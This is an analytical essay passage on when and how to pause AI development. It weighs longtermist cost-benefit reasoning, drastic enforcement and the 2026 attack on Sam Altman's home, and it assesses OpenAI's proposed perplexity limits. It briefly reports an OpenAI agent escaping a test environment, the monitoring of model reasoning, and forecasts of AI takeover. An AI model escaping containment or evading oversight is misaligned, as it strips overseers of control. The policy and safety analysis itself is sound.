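The participant who favours pausing now doubts that AI would help much with philosophy and long-term strategy, because developers train AI with enormous amounts of data or fast, easy feedback, and these fields provide little of either. AI might even set them back by producing persuasive but mistaken arguments or by telling people that their bad ideas are good. The defender of a later pause answers that capable AI could speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophy needs only thought, while science must wait for experiments. Both could be right if AI is a poor guide to philosophy at first but becomes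 a very productive one once it can reason well about ethics.

An early pause could also make a later one easier. In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, Grace argues that many people do not support a pause because they think it is impossible, and that a working example would change their minds. Governments would also have built the systems needed to carry out a pause. She doubts that anyone could stop AI at exactly the right moment, since development would continue while a pause was being arranged. One reader was less sure that an early pause would help, noting that the measures against COVID-19 may have left the public less willing to accept similar rules in another pandemic. Another thought an early pause was equally likely to help or hinder a later one.

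Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, gives further reasons not to wait. Human-level AI would be worth so much money that companies would lobby hard against stopping. It could also help one person in a garage do research that now takes a team of experts, which would make secret projects harder to detect. And it might change society so much that plans made today would no longer work. Dickens accepts one important counterargument, that mass unemployment could turn the public strongly against AI and create the political will for a pause.

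The best time to pause may also depend on whether rivals will stop. Alexander supports working for a global pause. If careful companies cannot get one, he thinks they should save any lead over less careful rivals for a pause at the last possible moment, when they could do alignment research with AI on the brink of superintelligence. This reason for waiting is much weaker if every major developer has agreed to stop, because the length of the pause no longer depends on anyone's lead.

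The risk of lock-in is another reason to pause earlier. A pause at human level would leave governments or companies with AI systems that might already be able to enforce a constitution indefinitely. An earlier pause would limit what they could make permanent, but it would probably have to last longer to allow the same amount of safety research, which would give it more time to become permanent itself. Someone who fears stagnation more than a permanent concentration of power therefore has a reason to prefer a later, shorter pause.

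## Whether astronomical stakes justify drastic measures

According to premise 9 of the argument for delay, people ought to take the option that the far future strongly favours, by the means that the proposal involves. Few people would object to the means if a legislature voted for a pause. But nothing in totalism or expected value restricts the argument to means of that kind. Suppose a measure cuts existential risk by *Δ* and kills *D* people, and that *N* future lives are at stake. A totalist who maximizes expected value should favour the measure whenever

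*ΔN* > *D*.

With Bostrom's lowest estimate of 10¹⁶ lives, cutting existential risk by just over 0.00001 percentage points would outweigh a billion deaths. An even smaller cut would outweigh lesser harms, such as imprisonment without trial or constant surveillance. The reasoning that makes a ten-year delay look like a small loss also seems to justify coercion, mass surveillance or force against AI developers. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, share the longtermist concern about catastrophes but say that the argument "overshoots".

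### The measures people have proposed

Lawsuits and moratoria are the mildest measures, because a court or legislature decides on them and the people affected can appeal. The campaign group PauseAI seeks a pause through protests, petitions and lobbying because, according to its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), it believes that "everyone deserves to be safe". Irving's call for a pause is likewise based on a 50% chance that AI kills everyone. Ord is a longtermist who prefers a moratorium, but a risk near that size would be a strong reason for one even if humanity had no long future to lose.

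Limits on computing power go further because they bind every developer, however careful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes capping the scale of AI training and restricting some AI research. The research restriction is more intrusive because it bars scientists from investigating some questions. The proposal cites the risks of extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse, all of which threaten people now alive.

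A treaty also needs enforcement. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky describes a treaty that would gather the specialized chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. He admits that this is an "invocation of force", but says that people could predict the force and avoid it by obeying the law. The reason for such measures appears in MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, offers possible wording but cautions that it was written by people who are not policymakers and have little knowledge of international law.

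Mass surveillance is more intrusive because it affects people who have nothing to do with AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, physicists might have discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million were willing to use it whatever the punishment, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide.

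Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve the worst problems between states, and people have widely differing motives. If individuals could easily build nuclear bombs, states would have to intercept anyone who began to prepare an attack. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officials respond to suspicious activity. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

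Bostrom does not recommend building a mass surveillance system. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and he reaches no overall verdict. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The forum essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. However, if the technology were as easy to use as in Bostrom's example, a few such people would be enough to cause one.

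This argument for surveillance does not depend on longtermism. Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of economic output for over a decade. Humanity could recover from either. The argument also supports only the power to suppress activities that nearly everyone strongly condemns, and AI research is not one of them. Inspectors enforcing limits on AI would mainly need to watch data centres, although Barnett thought that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require intrusive surveillance as well.

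The most drastic proposal is military force. In the TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for a ceiling on the computing power used in training, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. His reason again concerned people now alive, and he hoped that a child named Nina would live.

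A reader of the essay objected that this goes well beyond enforcing a treaty, because the strikes could hit countries that had never signed one. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complained that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his policy might cause. That criticism is strongest for readers who think AI is unlikely to cause extinction. Someone who expects extinction could see a small risk of nuclear war as the lesser danger, even without counting future generations.

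### Critics of the longtermist reasoning

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary criticizes longtermism in general. If trillions of future people count, she writes, even slightly improving the chance of avoiding extinction would be so important that "it would justify almost any means", including steps that led to millions of deaths. She grants that not all longtermists contemplate violence and that some oppose it, but she finds few safeguards to keep their calculations from resembling those of murderous dictators.

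Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported longtermism, has similarly argued in several essays that people who believe they are protecting a vast and nearly perfect future can come to see atrocities as justified, as followers of earlier utopian movements did. On this view, the peaceful intentions of today's longtermists offer limited reassurance, because later believers may act on the same ideas.

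Crary also rejects the method behind the calculations. Longtermists assume that people can measure wellbeing from a detached point of view and add it up across centuries. She thinks this hides injustice and makes disasters short of extinction seem minor. Her example is climate change, which disproportionately harms racialized and Indigenous people. The philosopher Peter Singer would keep the utilitarian approach but turn attention back to present suffering. Crary thinks this would leave the underlying mistake in place.

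Even for a strict totalist, a harmful measure is justified only if it lowers existential risk overall, and many drastic measures would probably raise it. This qualifies the claim about "almost any means" but does not fully answer the complaint about safeguards. If someone refrains from violence only because they calculate that it would fail, a miscalculation could remove the restraint.

### Attacks and threats in 2026

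Concern about such reasoning grew after April 10, 2026, when someone threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder. Authorities allege that he travelled from Texas to kill Altman. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty, and also reports several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Two days after the attack, there was gunfire at Altman's home, but Fortune (2026) reported that authorities had linked only the first attack to hatred of AI.

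*Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that, according to court documents, the suspect had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". These words express fear for people now alive and do not mention the far future. A court would also need much more evidence to establish a motive.

Safety organizations condemned the attack. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called it indefensible on the day it happened. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that PauseAI and a separate group, Stop AI, both said the suspect had never been a member. PauseAI acknowledged that he had joined its public online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message, and the group banned him after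 the attack. CNN's Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, describes mainstream safety groups quickly distancing themselves.

A commentator quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) thought it wrong to blame the safety community, but said people could misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so preventing radicalization required continuing effort. PauseAI argues that peaceful campaigns help prevent violence, because frightened people who have no campaign to join may act alone. Both could be right, since a movement can spread fear while giving most of its followers a lawful way to act on it.

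Even an explicit commitment to nonviolence may not restrain every member of a group. *You can't trust violence*, an essay published after the attack, says that Stop AI had such a policy from the start. Yet in 2025 a former leader disappeared after indicating that he might use violence against OpenAI, and the essay's author called AI companies to warn them. The author guesses that movements usually turn violent because their members face violent oppression, but admits exceptions such as the bombing of abortion clinics. That exception is uncomfortable for AI safety because the bombers also believed they were preventing deaths.

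### Replies that a totalist can accept

A totalist can reject private violence because it is unlikely to work. Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that shutting down one company or stopping one researcher would not change the course of AI development, because competitors would carry on.

Violence could also make lawful restraint harder to achieve. *You can't trust violence* predicts that it would discredit the safety movement, give governments a reason to suppress dissent, and lead them to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would impede public oversight and international cooperation. If a treaty would cut existential risk by two percentage points, and an attack lowered the chance of getting the treaty from 20% to 19%, the attack would add 0.02 percentage points to existential risk, an expected loss of two trillion of the 10¹⁶ lives at stake. Anyone who counts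 future lives must include this loss, so astronomical stakes also magnify the harm of an attack that backfires.

Another reply is that the more people there are who could take a drastic step alone, the more likely it is that one of them will take a harmful one by mistake. Suppose that a drastic act has a value of −1, and that several well-meaning people estimate this value independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the act would do good. If any one of them can carry it out, the chance that somebody does is 58% with five people and 97% with twenty. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The person who acts is usually the one with the most mistaken estimate, even if everyone is equally sincere.

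The usual remedy is to defer to the group. If the five people act only when a majority favours acting, the chance of the harmful act falls to about 3%. Deferring helps less when they make the same mistakes, for example because they have all read the same essays. The curse also affects AI developers. Shulman and Thornley, citing a 2016 paper by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, note that those who most underestimate the danger of deploying a system are the most likely to deploy it. The same reasoning is an argument for shared rules on when to launch AI and against individual action to stop it. The same objection would apply to a state that bombed another country's data centre on its own judgment, though less so if many governments had examined the evidence and agreed.

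Totalists should worry more than most people about the danger of entrenching a tyranny. The table shows how many percentage points restraining AI would have to cut from the risk of extinction to make up for each of three possible side effects. It assumes that survival is otherwise likely and that superintelligence would have prevented every death during a delay. In the table, the nuclear war kills five billion people and, on Ord's estimates, has about a one-in-50 chance of being an existential catastrophe. The tyranny halves the value of living people's remaining lives and makes the future nearly worthless.

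| Side effect of the measure | Cut needed if only people now alive count | Cut needed for a totalist |
|---|---|---|
| One year's delay of superintelligence | 0.8 | 0.0000007 |
| 1% chance of nuclear war | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 1% chance of permanent tyranny | 0.5 | 1 |

On these figures, longtermism makes a person about a million times as willing to accept a year's delay, 30 times as willing to risk nuclear war, and half as willing to risk permanent tyranny. The last result counts against broad surveillance, since a totalist should not accept even a tiny chance of permanent tyranny to prevent a disaster from which humanity would fully recover. Preventing a disaster that killed 1.2 billion people, or 15% of humanity, would not justify a 0.00002-percentage-point chance of such a tyranny. A milder loss of freedom can also matter, as in the Strong World Government case. Bostrom points out that a world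 government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

He also argues against waiting until the danger is obvious, because a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build and a new technology might not leave that much time. But the same system could help a tyrant as soon as it existed. A totalist has to compare the two risks, and cannot work out which is larger from the size of the future.

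### Limits that do not depend on results

All these replies would fail if a particular act of violence really would lower existential risk, but many people think the act would still be wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, says such violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". On this view, people have rights that limit what anyone may do to them, even for good ends. A totalist can support a rule against violence because the rule has good effects, but cannot treat it as a limit set by rights.

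Most theories of rights allow someone to use force to defend innocent people against a deadly threat, provided that the force is necessary, proportionate and likely to succeed. Private attacks on AI developers fail at least two of these conditions. They are unnecessary because people can campaign for laws instead, and they are unlikely to succeed because other developers would continue. A government that enforces a law against dangerous AI has a stronger justification for using force, since it can give notice, hold trials and hear appeals.

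Yudkowsky's defence of enforced treaties relies on this difference between lawful and unlawful force. A commenter on his 2026 essay replied that it is not the same as the difference between state and non-state force. The commenter argued that the English Parliament's use of force against Charles I was legitimate because the king had violated the norms that Parliament upheld. The example shows that governments can act lawlessly, which raises doubts about strikes on countries outside a treaty, but it does not justify attacks on companies by private individuals. The United Nations Charter allows states to use force against each other only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority.

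Some theories of rights permit violating someone's rights to prevent a disaster if the harm prevented exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is a million lives and every possible future life counts in expectation, cutting extinction risk by a hundredth of a millionth of a percentage point is enough to reach it. Rights would then hardly restrain longtermists. A defender of rights could avoid this by counting only people who exist or will exist anyway, or by requiring strong evidence that the disaster is likely and that the act would prevent it.

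Moral uncertainty is another reason for restraint, but its strength depends on how people handle that uncertainty. Suppose someone is 90% confident in totalism and 10% confident that killing innocent people is always wrong. If they average the two theories' values, the enormous values in totalism will usually outweigh the prohibition, even if they are only 1% confident in totalism. They could avoid this fanaticism about moral theories by giving the prohibition infinite weight, but then they could never do anything with the slightest chance of killing an innocent person, such as driving a car.

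Some philosophers instead imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain, and each gives way on what matters least to their theory. Totalist delegates would gain a great deal from funding safety research and slowing AI by law, and would lose little by renouncing violence that rarely works. Delegates for the rights theory would care more about the ban on killing than about how governments spend money. The two groups could therefore agree to reduce existential risk only by peaceful means. This model is more plausible than simple averaging, but there is no agreed way to work out the terms of such a bargain.

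### Arguing from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley propose a political limit that longtermists can accept without giving up their moral views. They argue that a policy built on the overwhelming value of future generations would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Governments might, for instance, cut pensions and medical care to fund sealed underground colonies, or pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that pose only very small existential risks. Voters would not keep a government that did this, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that longtermists should ask governments to apply the cost-benefit analysis they already use for road safety and pollution.

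Their example is a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that it would cost the United States less than $400 billion and cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. US regulators value reductions in the risk of death at $7 million or more per expected life saved. At $7 million, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Even if the whole benefit came ten years later and the government discounted it at 7% a year, it would be worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of this would go to Americans already alive, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations count for nothing.

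The programme includes up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance but leaves out the benefits that slower AI development would postpone, so it does not test the case for delay. Counting those benefits gives nearly the same result for Americans as the earlier calculation for everyone now alive. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can therefore support a short delay that removes a lot of risk, but rarely a long one.

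Shulman and Thornley think longtermists would lose little by accepting this limit in general. Many of the best ways to reduce existential risk are also cheap ways to save people alive today, and each further dollar spent on reducing the risk does less good. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, and so does an early-warning system that halves the second. If the warning system is already in place, safer research lowers the total risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. This reasoning applies less well to a long delay if safety research would make AI much safer but only after decades, because a less drastic policy might then leave most of the risk in place.

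Citizens could still choose to pay for more out of concern for future generations, but longtermists would have to persuade them. If Americans gave an average of $5 a year, the government would have $1.65 billion a year for projects such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization. There is some evidence that people can come to care more. In one survey, the share who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. It reached 77% when they were also told to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

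Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to keep to this policy in private as well as in public, even after governments have funded everything that passes the test. They compare this to Parfit's case of a driver who will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if he believes she will keep her promise to pay him once they reach town. If she is the kind of person who would break it when she no longer needed him, he leaves her in the desert. Similarly, voters who suspect that longtermists would impose extreme sacrifices on them after gaining power have good reason to keep longtermists out of power. Those voters would still be suspicious if longtermists would abandon their commitment whenever the expected value favoured doing so.

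Cost-benefit analysis restrains people whose case for drastic measures depends on the far future, but it does much less to restrain someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone soon. At $7 million a life, a measure that cut the risk of extinction by 50 percentage points would be worth over $1,100 trillion to Americans, or nearly 40 years of the country's economic output. But under Shulman and Thornley's proposal, people who hold that view have to persuade the government and its voters that the risk is that high, and cannot act on their own estimate.

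## A delay proposal assessed from start to finish

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Four days later, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of rival Anthropic, published a response to the measure of capability OpenAI wants to use for these limits. The limits would amount to a delay if they held back systems that labs would otherwise build.

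### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

Altman and Brockman's stated concern is human control, not the size of the far future. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and they see this as a reason both to keep building it and to limit it. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, but Altman and Brockman do not say where it should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen if a lab did not comply.

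They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are on text it has not seen. A score of 10 means that its predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Stronger models score lower, so a limit would forbid labs from training a model that scored below a certain number.

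In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. He writes that labs must prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. But he points out that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards for good results teach models to solve problems and behave as assistants. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) writes that Anthropic sees two problems with a limit on pretraining. Labs would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the time to find better training methods.

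Perplexity can fail to reflect large gains in capability, as it did for some of OpenAI's models. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 did about equally well in pretraining but have capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of the progress made in that period. It would restrict labs more today, because pretraining has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3. Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

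Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that labs could also game the measure. In their extreme example, a model that assigned zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, yet could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and his co-authors still think the limits would do good if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because labs could improve a flawed standard over time.

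### One formula for the whole judgment

Let *p*₀ be the risk of existential catastrophe without the delay and *p*₁ the risk with it. (The chances of survival, written *p* and *p′* earlier, are 1 − *p*₀ and 1 − *p*₁.) The delay lasts *D* years, with a background risk of *h* per year. It has a chance *s* of becoming permanent stagnation, and it reduces the value of the surviving future by a proportion *k*. If *T* is the effective length of the future, the lost time reduces the future's value by a share *D*/*T*.

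Without the delay, the expected value of the future is (1 − *p*₀)*V*. With the delay, it is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *hD*)(1 − *s*)(1 − *k*)(1 − *D*/*T*)*V*.

When *hD*, *s*, *k* and *D*/*T* are all small, their products with one another are negligible. Subtracting the first value from the second and dividing by *V* then gives

net gain ≈ (*p*₀ − *p*₁) − (1 − *p*₁)(*hD* + *s* + *k* + *D*/*T*).

A gain of one percentage point is worth as much as cutting the risk of catastrophe by one point with no side effects. The side effects are multiplied by 1 − *p*₁ because they matter only if civilization avoids catastrophe. If the delay improves the surviving future, *k* is negative. Setting *s* and *k* to zero and *D* to one year gives the earlier rule for when to stop waiting.

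### A worked case

All the numbers in this case are illustrative. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10% without the limits. With them, it falls to 6% if development stays with the labs that accept them, but rises to 16% if less careful developers overtake those labs. If the chance of such displacement is 20%, then

*p*₁ = (0.8 × 6%) + (0.2 × 16%) = 8%.

Suppose also that the limits delay superintelligence by five years, and that background risk is 0.02% a year. This is less than a third of the rate implied by Ord's estimates, because labs could still use models below the limit to defend against pandemics, and superintelligence might not remove every danger. The table gives the remaining assumptions and shows how far each number could change, with the others fixed, before the gain disappeared.

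| Effect of the limits | Value assumed | Contribution to the gain, in points | Value at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of catastrophe | *p*₁ = 8% | +2.00 | 8.5% |
| Background risk | *h* = 0.02% a year | −0.09 | 0.13% a year |
| Permanent stagnation | *s* = 1% | −0.92 | 1.6% |
| A worse surviving future | *k* = 0.5% | −0.46 | 1.1% |
| Lost time | *T* = 1 billion years | −0.0000005 | 870 years |

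The total is about +0.5 points, so the limits are worthwhile. If the chance of permanent stagnation is 2% instead of 1%, the total is about −0.4 and the limits do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

The lost time doesn't affect the answer, because even the background risk, the smallest of the other losses, is 200,000 times as large. If the future lasts only 10,000 years, the loss from the lost time is 0.05 points, or about 0.08 when we include everyone who dies during the five years. The gain would disappear only if the effective length of the future were below about 870 years, as it is in Thorstad's model with a constant risk of 20% per century.

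Two of the argument's moral assumptions matter much more. The first is that the future after a catastrophe is worthless. If every catastrophe were an AI takeover that preserved more than about a quarter of the future's value, the gain would disappear. The second is that future people count. The limits fail for someone who counts only people now alive and expects superintelligence to prevent all deaths, because about 310 million people would die during a five-year delay, while cutting the risk by two percentage points would save an expected 160 million.

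The proposal's methods raise few problems because labs would adopt the limits voluntarily. Imposing the limits on other countries by force would need a separate defence.

### Common mistakes

Someone who weighs the cut in risk only against lost time will approve of almost any delay that makes AI safer. In the worked case, they would calculate a gain of two points, nearly four times the correct figure. They would calculate the same gain if the chance of stagnation were 2%, even though the limits would then do more harm than good.

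It is also easy to count a risk twice. The 8% figure for *p*₁ already includes displacement, so subtracting another two points for it would turn a gain of 0.5 points into a loss of 1.5. A pandemic that ends civilization during the delay belongs only in *h*. A dictatorship that destroys nearly all the future's value belongs in *p*₁, while one that makes the future slightly worse belongs in *k*.

People on both sides may treat *p*₁ as known. A supporter who assumes the limits will work as intended uses 6% and finds a gain of 2.5 points, while an opponent who assumes displacement uses 16% and finds a loss of 7.3 points. The average of 8% is the right figure for expected value, but it depends on a guess that the chance of displacement is 20%. A 25% chance would remove the gain.

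This mistake would do less harm if labs could revise the limits. Suppose labs noticed displacement half the time and then lifted the limits early enough to bring the risk back to 10%. Then *p*₁ would be 7.4%, and the gain would roughly double to 1.1 points.

Following maxipok can lead someone to ignore *k*, which is a mistake. With a 2% chance of stagnation, the limits still raise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe from 90% to about 90.1%, so someone following maxipok would approve of them. But the limits also make the surviving future 0.5% worse, which loses several times as much expected value as that increase adds.

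### Evidence that would change each number

Better evidence about how much AI speeds up its own development would help to estimate *p*₀. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The evaluator METR studied the speed-up inside Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders may learn more from the figures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

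Forecasts for the next year are a poor substitute for *p*₀. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports Christiano's view that AIs could take over within six to 12 months. If the limits merely postponed a takeover by five years, they would greatly reduce the risk over the next year but leave the transition risk unchanged. If they instead removed a fifth of the transition risk, as in the worked case, and had the same side effects, they would be worthwhile only if *p*₀ were above about 7.5%.

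The best evidence about *p*₁ would come from delays that have already happened. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a test environment. A month earlier, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had described work on securing its research environments, monitoring models' written reasoning and advancing alignment research. If OpenAI published how much more misbehaviour its monitors caught after the pause than before, others could judge what the pause had achieved, though they would also need to know whether the monitors would work on stronger models.

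Evidence that labs were getting around the limits would raise *p*₁. Larsen and colleagues think further training may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. Labs might also save up better algorithms until the limit rose, which could cause the sudden jump in capability that Belrose feared. The three authors respond that the limits would then be harmful only if the faster progress later outweighed the time gained, but they would prefer to restrict algorithmic research as well. In the worked case, the gain disappears if, without displacement, the limits reduce the risk to only 6.7% instead of 6%.

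The chance of displacement depends on who joins and whether anyone can verify compliance. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The signatories say competitive pressure prevents any lab from slowing down alone, and many American policymakers fear losing the lead to China. Commitments from Chinese developers would therefore be more reassuring than an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic.

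*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) examines how to verify a related plan, in which companies move computing power away from capability research. It finds that companies' own records would not be enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. Auditors of a perplexity limit would also have to decide what counted as gaming the limit.

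The five-year delay in the worked case is much longer than any delay labs have announced. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. At 0.02% a year, six weeks adds only about 0.002 percentage points of background risk. If the delay had no lasting side effects, almost any real improvement in safety would justify it. Evidence that models just below the limit were helping people make bioweapons would raise *h*, as would evidence that superintelligence could reliably stop them. Evidence about *T* is hardly worth seeking, because no plausible estimate above a few thousand years would change the result.

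The terms for raising the limits would be the best evidence about *s*. Altman and Brockman expect the limits to loosen, but they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Someone who accepts that warning might keep a limit in place after researchers had solved alignment. The chance of stagnation would be lower if each limit had a published test for passing it, or expired on a set date unless labs renewed it. It would also be lower once labs had passed such a test and moved beyond a limit for the first time.

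For *k*, the main question is who would set the limits. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they do not describe how society would decide. If the leading labs set the limits, they could write rules that protected them from newer competitors. If a government set them and exempted its own military, the limits could help concentrate power permanently. An independent body that applied the same limits to everyone and had to publish its reasons would make both outcomes less likely.
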